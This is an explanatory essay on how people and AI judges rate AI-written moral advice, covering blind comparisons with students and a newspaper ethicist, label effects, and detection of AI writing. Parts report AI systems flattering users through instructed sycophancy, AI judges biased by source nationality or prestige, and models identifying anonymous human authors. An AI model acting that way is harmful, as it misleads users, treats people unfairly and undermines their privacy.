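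Allen and colleagues added the comparative version because a machine could fail the original test if judges recognised it by answers wiser than most people's. A machine can therefore pass the comparative test and fail the original, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

### GPT-4 against undergraduates

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of US adults to compare ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action was or wasn't wrong. Some of the actions were moral offences, and others only broke a social convention. An undergraduate had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4 the other. Of the 299 people who completed the survey, the researchers excluded 13 who failed attention or comprehension questions, leaving 286.

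In one scenario, a man who wants money for drugs holds a passer-by at gunpoint. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and robbed "a hard-working person" to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and was perpetuating "a cycle of addiction and harm". Both condemned him, so raters were comparing two explanations of the same verdict.

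Participants first compared unlabeled passages without being told that a computer had written any of them. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which response they agreed with more and which responder was more virtuous, by choosing A, B or no preference. GPT-4 did better on almost every question and passed the comparative test. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people tended to rate its answers as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational.

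The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked the same people to pick it out. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but people did significantly better. Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, reported that participants were right in 80% of cases. But according to The Psychologist, about 80% of participants were right more than half the time, which takes less skill. Someone with a two-in-three chance of getting each pair right would identify at least six out of ten about 79% of the time, compared with 38% for someone who was only guessing.

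GPT-4 therefore failed the original test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised its passages because they seemed better than the students'.

Some of the ten questions suit a blind test better than others. Raters can decide which passage they agree with without knowing who wrote it, but whether a responder is virtuous or trustworthy depends on how that responder behaves. On questions about character, the blind raters could only report what sort of person each passage suggested.

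The choice of texts also limits the result. Every participant read the same ten pairs, so adding participants would not show how GPT-4 compares with students on other questions. The researchers selected the best answers from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course, which should have favored the students, but getting higher ratings than a student's few sentences doesn't show that GPT-4 can match an expert.

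### GPT-4o against a newspaper columnist

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. In 2025 Dillion and colleagues published a comparison of his advice with GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 US participants, who had not been told that an AI was involved, rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Only the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In another study by the same team, 501 adults preferred moral explanations by the older GPT-3.5-turbo to those by other members of the public, but the differences were small.

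GPT-4 had a narrower lead over the same columnist in a study by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. They used 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after the model's release, so GPT-4 could not have learned Appiah's answers to them. Dillion and colleagues had less protection against this, because GPT-4o's training data partly overlapped in time with the columns they used.

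Meincke and colleagues also recruited raters with more relevant experience. People from an online survey platform judged GPT-4's advice more useful 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3%, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. Only the first figure differed significantly from an even split. Only 11 of the experts made these choices, and the margin of error runs from about a third to three-quarters. When other participants rated each piece of advice separately, GPT-4's and Appiah's scored about the same. In a larger follow-up experiment, 212 people who saw both pieces of advice without labels chose GPT-4's 53.7% of the time.

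The safest conclusion is that blind readers find GPT-4's advice about as useful as Appiah's. But Appiah is only one expert, and he wrote for newspaper readers who chose to read his column. Survey participants working through several dilemmas may prefer more direct advice. A priest or hospital ethicist who could ask the person questions might also give better advice than Appiah or GPT-4 could in a single reply.

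### How much of the preference is style?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes GPT-4's high ratings in Aharoni and colleagues' study to the model's writing style. This reply to the study appeared in the same journal in November 2025.

The original passages are consistent with this explanation. GPT-4's first answers were much longer than the students', so Aharoni and colleagues told it to use at most 600 characters. Its final passages still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. The researchers adjusted the line spacing to make the difference less obvious, but a longer passage has more room for both reasons and polish. In the gunman example, GPT-4 also used the language of rights and autonomy, which may sound more like ethics than a complaint about robbing a hard-working person.

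Vocabulary may have helped GPT-4o against Appiah too. Dillion and colleagues found that its advice contained more moral and positive language than his. According to The Decoder, this could explain part of its advantage, but not all. Making an AI's answers seem more human can reduce the difference in style. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) did this by shortening them and adding typos. But shortening an answer may also remove some of its reasons, so a change in its ratings couldn't be attributed to style alone.

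A crossed experiment could separate the effect of style from the effect of the reasons given. An editor would rewrite the students' reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the students' style, and blind raters would score both rewrites and both originals. The scores below are invented.

| Whose reasons | In the students' style | In GPT-4's style |
|---|---|---|
| Students' | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4's | 5.2 | 6.0 |

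An ordinary comparison includes only the students' own passages (5.0) and GPT-4's own (6.0), a difference of one point. In this example, style accounts for 0.8 of that point and better reasons for 0.2. The real split could just as easily be the reverse. Blinding alone can't show how much each contributes, because raters still see the style.

Style can make advice more useful, and usefulness is what Meincke and colleagues asked about. Someone deciding what to do about an unfaithful husband may get more help from clear, kind advice than from the same reasons in a muddled paragraph. But clarity doesn't make the advice more likely to be right. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch said that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its ethical advice is good.

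### Harder cases and newer models

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that AI models do well on some moral questions but not others, which suggests that raters care about more than polish. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, twelve scenarios from earlier research. They also collected answers from members of the public and kept the best one for each scenario. Then 590 raters compared pairs of answers from unnamed "participants". Four of the models did significantly better than the human answers at identifying the morally relevant features of a case. GPT-4o had the largest lead, equivalent to winning about 58% of its comparisons with a human answer. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any question.

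The researchers then wrote twelve new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and none did significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons with a human answer. The models presumably wrote as fluently as before, so the raters must have been responding to something besides fluency. However, the two experiments had different raters and human writers, which may explain some of the change.

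Professional philosophers also answered the new scenarios, and the raters scored their answers no higher than the public's. Philosophers may be no better than other people at everyday dilemmas, or lay raters may not recognize their better answers. If lay raters can't recognize better answers, they also couldn't tell whether a model had reached expert level.

The raters did not agree strongly among themselves. On average, about 73% of those who saw the same comparison sided with the majority, but with around ten raters per comparison, random choices would have produced an average majority of a little over 60%.

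All these blind comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but they scored the models against criteria written by philosophers instead of collecting blind human ratings. The criteria come from MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas that lists the points a good analysis of each should cover. An AI judge checked whether each model's analysis covered these points, and the models scored about 71% on average.

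Zhu and Lazar argue that this score underestimates the models, because nobody can fit every relevant point into one answer. When they asked three leading models to write lists of criteria, as the philosophers had done, the lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's rules allowed. Rewriting these criteria raised the models' average score to 89%.

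This approach checks whether an analysis covers what it should, which measuring people's preferences doesn't. But the test may be so easy that it can't distinguish a good moral reasoner from a mediocre one. Lists by Mistral 7B, a small older model, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than lists by the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI models also did the scoring and rewriting. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the method doesn't properly test whether a model's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists.

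### How a wrong verdict can win

Suppose someone asks whether campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners is as admirable as campaigning to free wrongfully convicted ones. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people consider the first campaign much less moral, while the models tested rated the two about equally. Assume for this example that the people are right, and that a panel reads two replies without being told who wrote them.

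The first reply is "No. One lot are innocent and the other lot did it. Not the same thing at all." The second is "Both campaigns begin with compassion, and with a refusal to define people by the worst moment of their lives. Those who give their time to either are affirming the dignity of every human being, and they deserve equal respect."

The second reply never mentions guilt, the one fact that separates the two cases. Suppose 35 out of 100 raters notice this and choose the first reply, while the other 65 choose the second because it seems more thoughtful. Most raters have then chosen the reply with the wrong verdict, even though none of them knew who wrote either one. Recruiting 10,000 raters would give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer the second reply, but its verdict would still be wrong.

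A blind preference therefore measures quality as perceived by a particular group of raters. Participants who called GPT-4o's advice "more morally correct" than Appiah's were giving their opinion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that he saw no reason to trust the average verdict of online workers reading quickly over an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. This is a fair objection to treating the ratings as proof, but Appiah's verdicts are not ground truth either. The prisoners example depends on assuming which verdict is right, and many of the dilemmas people send to an advice column have no agreed answer.

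Matching public opinion would not provide the missing standard. *Position* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI moral reasoning, distinguishes sharing people's values from correctly applying moral principles to a case, and concludes that existing tests mostly measure the first. It is also hard to establish that a model shares people's values. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which older ChatGPT models predicted how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual ratings but were clearly off for 52 of the situations.

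A winning answer also doesn't show that the model would give the same verdict again. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choice between them. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

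Researchers can test for this kind of error without knowing the right answer. If two descriptions of a case differ only in an irrelevant detail, and a model condemns the action in one but approves of it in the other, at least one verdict must be wrong. A panel that reads only one verdict cannot detect the inconsistency, and could give either one a high score if the model explains it well.

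## What changes when the judge is told that an AI wrote the text?

When Meincke and colleagues hid who wrote each piece of ethical advice, people chose GPT-4's over Appiah's 53.7% of the time. Another group read the same advice with the true author named above each piece, and chose GPT-4's 46.8% of the time. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the labels account for the difference of about seven percentage points. A third group saw only the dilemmas, and in 27.4% of cases said they would rather have advice from an AI such as ChatGPT than from a human expert.

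The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% suggests that reading the advice overcame much of people's reluctance, but the two groups also answered different questions. People who saw no advice said whom they would like to hear from, while those who read the advice said which piece was more useful. Someone could find a chatbot's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice doesn't have this problem.

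Participants also rated each piece out of seven. In the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4's advice averaged 5.05 without a label and 4.90 with one, a drop that could be due to chance, while Appiah's rose from 4.94 to 5.18. The labels therefore raised Appiah's ratings more than they lowered GPT-4's. Appiah is both a human and an expert, and the experiment can't show which of these raised his ratings. Such small changes could reverse the majority's choice because the two advisers were nearly tied without labels.

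### When readers guess the source

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied what readers believed about the source instead of telling them the source. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family. Each answer was a yes or no with a short reason. Some scenarios were everyday choices, such as when to buy a computer. Others were moral dilemmas, either impersonal, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five, or personal, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Another 230 people read some of the answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it.

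Readers agreed less with answers they believed were written by AI, whatever the true source. But in the personal dilemmas, they agreed more with the newer of the two models' answers than with people's. They guessed the source correctly 71% of the time for that model's set of answers and 64% for the older model's, so they often attributed an AI answer they liked to a human.

Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, but they did not randomly assign readers' beliefs about who wrote each answer. Disliking an answer may lead a reader to decide that a machine wrote it. Cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" predicted disagreement, and readers also took them as a sign of AI, although the models were no more likely than people to endorse sacrificing one person to save several. A reader who finds "it saves five lives" chilling could therefore reject the verdict and suspect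 a machine without either judgment causing the other. The link between belief and agreement was also not significant for the newer model's answers to personal dilemmas, where moral conflict was strongest.

Some people distrust a machine's moral authority when they know they are dealing with a machine. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, quotes a participant who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others had similar doubts even when the robot's advice matched their own thinking. But in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that people's willingness to act on an AI's verdict depended on whether it fitted their existing beliefs and on how positive they felt about AI in general. A small average effect of labeling a text as AI-written could therefore hide larger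 effects in opposite directions.

### Bad arguments under a human label

None of these studies can show whether a label makes people's moral judgments more or less accurate, because there is no ground truth to compare them with. Whether an argument contains a fallacy comes closer to having one. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logical accuracy of online news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a common fallacy. One argued that people in Nepal should stay afraid of snakes because that tradition had saved many lives.

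Each participant saw 32 comments, either all with the same label or all without one. Humans had written every comment with AI assistance, regardless of the label.

| Label | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

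Comments without a fallacy had an average rating of about 3.8, which varied little with the label. Readers who saw no label therefore rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, but the gap was only about half a point for readers who saw a human label. Readers who saw an AI label were nearly as good at spotting bad arguments as those who saw no label.

People who believed a human had come up with the comments may have read less carefully. The two groups that gave the most forgiving ratings finished in about 25 minutes on average, versus about 28 for the rest, and were just as confident in their judgments. This resembles the earlier example of a reader who checks less carefully after seeing a trusted name.

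In Nahar and colleagues' study, the difference between the human and AI labels was about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. In Festor and colleagues' study of break-up advice, the same change of label lowered ratings of human texts by only 0.12. The larger effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size, especially since even experts often disagree about which comments in Nahar and colleagues' collection are fallacious. The topics were also fairly neutral, such as culture and digital rights. But moral arguments often appeal to nature or tradition too, and the same carelessness could cause readers to miss those fallacies.

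### Persuasion with and without a label

The label mattered much less when researchers measured whether a text changed people's minds. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

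Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. Compared with no label, the difference was 0.11 points. Of the readers who saw a label, 92% believed it. The result rules out the possibility that the AI label removes all of a message's influence, but not that it removes a quarter. Older readers moved about three points less with the AI label than with the human one, a statistically significant difference.

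Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, and their labels described both the AI and the human as experts. The messages relied on evidence, which may persuade people regardless of who presents it. A plain "AI-generated" label on a personal appeal might reduce its persuasiveness more.

An AI label can even make people more receptive to a message they disagree with. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read a message that opposed their own position, for example a case against vaccination for someone who supported it. Those who thought an AI had written the message were more open to it, more willing to share it or look for more information, and less hostile towards the other side. Tormala attributes this to people seeing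 AI as well informed and unbiased, with no wish to win an argument.

This advantage should disappear if people stop believing that the AI is neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports such a loss. Greater openness is also an advantage only if readers benefit from it, and Tormala points out that people could become more receptive to false claims as well as true ones.

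*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* suggests that an AI might also correct people without making them lose face, because people worry less about being judged by a computer. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of 554 people, by Ballot and colleagues, in which talking to a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought it was human. Gallegos and colleagues cite similar research on conversations in which the label made no significant difference.

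### Mislabelled financial advice

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tried to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing style. For each of eight money problems, they wrote the same recommendation, with the same facts and figures, in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum. The 285 participants saw the advice with correct labels, wrong labels or none.

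People rated AI-style advice 0.42 standard deviations higher, both for fit to the situation and overall, when it was labelled as coming from a planner or forum member than when it had no label. The other eight ratings of that advice, including trust and willingness to follow it, did not change significantly. Correct labels also raised ratings of fit, by 0.40 standard deviations, so part of the 0.42 gain in fit may have come from having any label at all.

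Even without labels, people rated planner-style advice above AI-style advice on eight of the ten measures, so the style mattered too. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a comparison in which people rated AI-written vaccination messages above real ones from the CDC, the US public health agency, when they couldn't see the sources, but preferred the CDC's when they could. The label's effect is harder to interpret here because naming the CDC adds the prestige of a health authority, so dislike of AI can't explain the whole reversal.

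### Why the label helps in some cases and hurts in others

These studies measured different things. Suppose you are deciding whether to report a colleague who is falsifying expenses, and you read an argument that you should because others are taking the blame. You could think the argument mediocre but become more inclined to report him because you hadn't considered the others, or you could think it excellent and still do nothing. An AI label might lower your opinion of the writing without making you forget what you learned from it.

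Labels often affect people's ratings of a text more than their opinions on its subject, perhaps because asking people to rate a text also invites them to think about its author. But the source can affect persuasion too. Hovland and Weiss's students initially changed their opinions far more for trusted sources than for distrusted ones. Those sources differed enormously in credibility, while Gallegos and colleagues compared one supposed expert with another.

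The effect of an AI label also depends on who people would otherwise imagine wrote the text. The same reader could, without contradiction, trust an AI less than an ethicist like Appiah, because it lacks a philosopher's experience and standing, but more than a political opponent, because it lacks an opponent's motives.

What people do can differ from their ratings even more than their opinions do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people discuss how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some talked to ChatGPT-5.5 and others to another participant, and all were truthfully told which. People rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human for both trustworthiness and how convincing its advice was. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human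 advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not significant.

The study did not isolate the effect of the label, because the AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and took the participant's side more often. More than a third of the people paired with a human also doubted that they were talking to one. Still, the study shows that people can openly prefer an AI's moral advice without acting on it any more than on a stranger's. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's and the humans' suggestions both averaged around £36, so people had little reason to donate differently.

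Earlier studies disagree on whether AI advice influences behaviour as much as human advice does. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) cites studies in which people followed AI and human advice to a similar extent in ethical decisions. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Babin and Chauhan in which human advice produced more generous behaviour in economic games than AI advice did.

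A label can also change what people think of an adviser without reducing the adviser's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect, perhaps because most people already assumed this. A stronger warning, that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, slightly lowered their trust in it but did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to apologise.

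Only some of this evidence concerns moral judgments. Meincke and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they randomly showed or hid the source of identical moral advice. Garcia and colleagues also used moral verdicts but did not assign beliefs about the source. Maier and colleagues studied a moral choice but did not isolate the label's effect, and Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot gave only one-sided advice. The findings on fallacies, policies, health and money concern questions that facts or logic can do more to settle. People may care more about the source of a moral verdict, particularly if they doubt that a machine can understand one.

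### Do AI judges respond to labels too?

An organiser might use an AI judge to avoid human prejudice. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) assess 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics, for a total of 192,000 assessments. The researchers named no source for some assessments, and for others credited the statement to another AI model or to a person of a given nationality.

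Without a named source, the models agreed closely with one another and with their own repeated answers. This agreement broke down once the researchers named a source. All four models, particularly the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, gave lower scores to statements attributed to Chinese people. Agreement in the blind condition doesn't prove that the models were right, since they may have learned the same mistakes from similar training texts.

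Haverals and Martin's AI judges of literary style responded to labels more strongly than people did. Nahar and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same comments and labels as their human participants, and found that the models responded less strongly than people. The models' ratings of logical accuracy did not differ significantly between any two labels. These models were newer than Germani and Spitale's, which may explain some of the improvement. The task may also matter, because a model can find a fallacy in the text, while how well a text fits a style is partly a matter of taste.

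These models ignored the label, but that did not make them good judges. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points above fallacious ones, while the gap was 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. For people who saw no label, the gap was about 1.4, so they distinguished good arguments from bad at least as well as any of the three models. The models did better than people mainly when people had seen a human label. All three models were also more confident than the human readers, even about fallacious comments.

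AI judges can respond to prestige too. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to review ten published scientific papers under invented author names, each paired with one of two elite universities or two less prestigious ones nearby. A less prestigious affiliation raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, although the model gave the papers nearly the same quality scores. That difference is far smaller than the gap between Smith and Inoua among human reviewers, but a journal that used one model for every submission would apply the same bias to all of them.

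The experiment produced more than 400,000 outputs, so it can detect small effects on these ten papers, but it is weak evidence of how the model would treat others. Removing names may not be enough to blind an AI judge. GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the ten papers, and the researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

Relying on a source is more reasonable when a judge has nothing else to judge by. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models contradictory facts about fictional people, places and organisations. Most favoured government sources and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Since the facts came without reasons, this could be a sensible use of the source. But the researchers could reverse the preference by repeating the claim from the less credible source, which adds no independent evidence.

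Models may also favour AI-written text. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which models preferred AI-generated information when their sources conflicted. If a model responds to something in the writing, hiding the author's name won't remove the preference. An organiser would have to compare AI and human texts that make the same case in different words, as Kapadia and colleagues did with financial advice.

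Label effects are easier to measure in AI judges than in people. A person who rates an argument under one label will remember it when they see it under another, so researchers have to compare different groups of readers. A model with no memory of earlier sessions can judge the same text repeatedly under every label. Before using a model to assess moral arguments, an organiser could test it for label effects on those arguments.

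## Can readers be kept from recognising AI writing?

Removing the label "written by AI" may not hide the source of a text, because readers may recognise it from the style. Those who do may judge the text much as if the label were still there.

### What gives AI writing away

Garcia and colleagues found that readers tended to think a human had written a moral verdict if it was short, contained typing errors or used the first person. These were good clues, because the models wrote longer answers, rarely made typing errors and seldom used "I". The models also tended to repeat the wording of the question, as in "it is not appropriate to leave this man by the side of the road", and readers came to take the word "appropriate" as a sign of AI writing, along with the cost-benefit words mentioned earlier.

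Aharoni and colleagues removed some of these cues before comparing GPT-4 with students. They corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and deleted phrases like "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers. Once participants knew that a computer had written one passage in each pair, they still identified it 71% of the time on average, with rates from 58% to 82% depending on the pair. About 70% mentioned word choice as a clue, and about 70% mentioned length. Participants gave these reasons after learning about the computer, so the reasons may partly be guesses about their own thinking.

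### How often people can tell

Most people are poor at spotting AI text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies of text, pictures and voices, and only 2 of the 24 results for text were clearly better than chance. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found no reliable difference in how they rated human and AI writing.

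Ramos's count slightly understates how well people recognise AI writing. He based each study's margin of error on the number of readers, regardless of how many texts they read, so small panels could hardly ever count as clearly above chance. For example, two experienced raters identified AI-written applications to a physiotherapy course with 97% and 99% accuracy, but he did not count them as clearly above chance.

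Practice with AI seems to make readers much better at recognising its writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, and judge which were AI-written. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing correctly identified 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, so they were close to guessing. The five who used AI heavily for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. The first group was nearly as confident as the second.

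The heavy users looked for words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The others suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true.

The majority verdict of the five heavy users was wrong on only one of 300 articles over five rounds, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or disguised to seem human. But five people are a small sample. One of them caught only 5 of 30 articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and none of the 30 that the researchers had disguised. All the models, including o1-pro, are now old.

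### What software can tell

A judge who can't recognise AI writing can ask a chatbot to identify it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave current models a single text and a simple prompt, with no web access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. These results match those of Pangram, a commercial detector. In 2024, GPT-4o did little better than chance on a smaller set of such texts.

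False alarms may be more common on new writing. Among news articles published after the models' release that Pangram classified as human-written, the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% as AI-written. Some of these flags may be correct, because nobody checked who wrote the articles.

Pangram and its competitor GPTZero also raised few false alarms in other tests. Neither misclassified any of the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 1%. Texts by people who used some AI help are harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both detectors flagged many more human writers when the researchers counted a result of "mixed" as AI use. An organiser who lets human experts polish their answers with AI can therefore expect less reliable detection.

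Current models can also recognise AI ideas in human prose. Desai and colleagues tested this with stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of a small sample. For one story about a lantern and a firefly, it attributed the prose to a person because of grammatical mistakes, and the ideas to AI because of stock choices and a moral stated at the end.

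### Naming the author

A reader can sometimes identify which company's model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although it did much worse with other companies' models. An AI judge that compares texts by several models may therefore be able to identify those written by its own maker's models.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could name human authors. One of the researchers had helped run ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and had access to 15,136 unpublished anonymous reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of these reviews without a list of candidates. On newly published texts, it was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence.

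Well-known authors are the easiest to identify. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of every story when the writer had more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories when the writer had no profile there. Blinding is therefore weakest for the most prestigious authors when the judge can use a chatbot. For example, a philosopher with a long-running newspaper column would be hard to anonymise.

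An author's choice of subject and approach helps identify them. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave an older model a paper's title and abstract, along with the names of the true author and four other experts in the field. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Twenty researchers given the same task were right only 11% of the time, which suggests that they often found the wrong candidates more plausible than the right one.

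Rewriting gives partial protection. When Desai and colleagues had an AI disguise the style of private peer reviews, the share that two models could attribute to their authors fell from about 41% to 15%. For stories by authors already very familiar to Opus 5.5, the number attributed fell only from 32 out of 34 to an average of 27.5.

### How much of the penalty survives

Suppose that believing a text to be AI-written costs it *d* points, and that readers guess the source correctly with probability *a*, whichever kind of text they are reading. An AI text then loses *d* points with probability *a*, for an average loss of *ad*. A human text loses *d* points only when a reader wrongly takes it for AI, for an average loss of (1 − *a*)*d*. Subtracting one from the other gives

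remaining bias = *d*(2*a* − 1)

If readers are only guessing, *a* is 0.5 and the bias disappears. At 75% accuracy, half of the penalty remains, and at 80% accuracy, 60% does. With the 0.8-point penalty from the earlier invented example and 75% accuracy, AI texts lose 0.6 points on average, and human texts lose 0.2 because some are mistaken for AI. The comparison is still biased against the AI texts by 0.4 points.

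Real readers are often better at identifying one kind of text than the other. In that case, the surviving share is the proportion of AI texts they call AI minus the proportion of human texts they call AI. The table shows this share for the readers in Aharoni and colleagues' study and for the two groups in Russell and colleagues' first round.

| Readers | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Share of penalty that survives |
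|---|---|---|---|
| People who rarely or never write with AI | 57% | 52% | 5% |
| Survey participants choosing between two passages | 71% | 29% | 42% |
| People who write with AI often | 93% | 4% | 89% |

The formula assumes that guessing a text was written by AI lowers a reader's rating as much as a label would. A reader who only half suspects AI may lower the rating less, so the table may overstate the bias.

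Readers are also less likely to recognise AI writing if they are not thinking about AI while they rate the texts. After the blind ratings, but before mentioning computers, Aharoni and colleagues asked participants who they thought had written the passages. Only 7 of 286 suggested a non-human source, and more than half thought the writers were undergraduates. Prejudice against AI can hardly have affected those ratings, although the same people identified GPT-4's passages fairly well a few minutes later. Ramos describes a small study of text conversations in which people identified their partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot, and 52% if they did not. By the formula, 70% of the penalty would remain in the first group and 4% in the second.

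The formula should therefore use the accuracy of readers' beliefs while they are rating, which may be much lower than their accuracy when they are asked to look for AI. But the 286 participants gave their ratings in the early days of GPT-4, and most had little experience of chatbots. Readers today may be quicker to suspect AI without prompting.

### Guessing "AI" because the answer is good

To check whether blinding worked, an organiser can ask readers to guess the source. Medical researchers have long asked patients in drug trials to guess their treatment, and have found the answers hard to interpret. Patients who get better may conclude that they had the real drug, so their correct guesses can result from the drug's success rather than a flaw in the blinding.

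*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) examines this in women trying to conceive. Doctors scratched the womb lining of half the women, hoping to improve fertility, and gave the rest a sham procedure. The researchers randomly assigned the women to guess their treatment either early or about three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant. The scratching had no detectable effect on pregnancy, but all 9 treated women who were pregnant at the late guess thought they had received the real procedure, compared with 51% of those who were not pregnant. In the sham group, 5 of the 8 pregnant women thought so, compared with 24% of the others.

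The early guesses couldn't depend on pregnancy, and they showed that the blinding had failed for another reason. Of the women who guessed early, 70% of the treated group and 29% of the sham group believed they had received the real procedure. The real procedure hurt much more, and pain was the most common reason treated women gave for guessing correctly.

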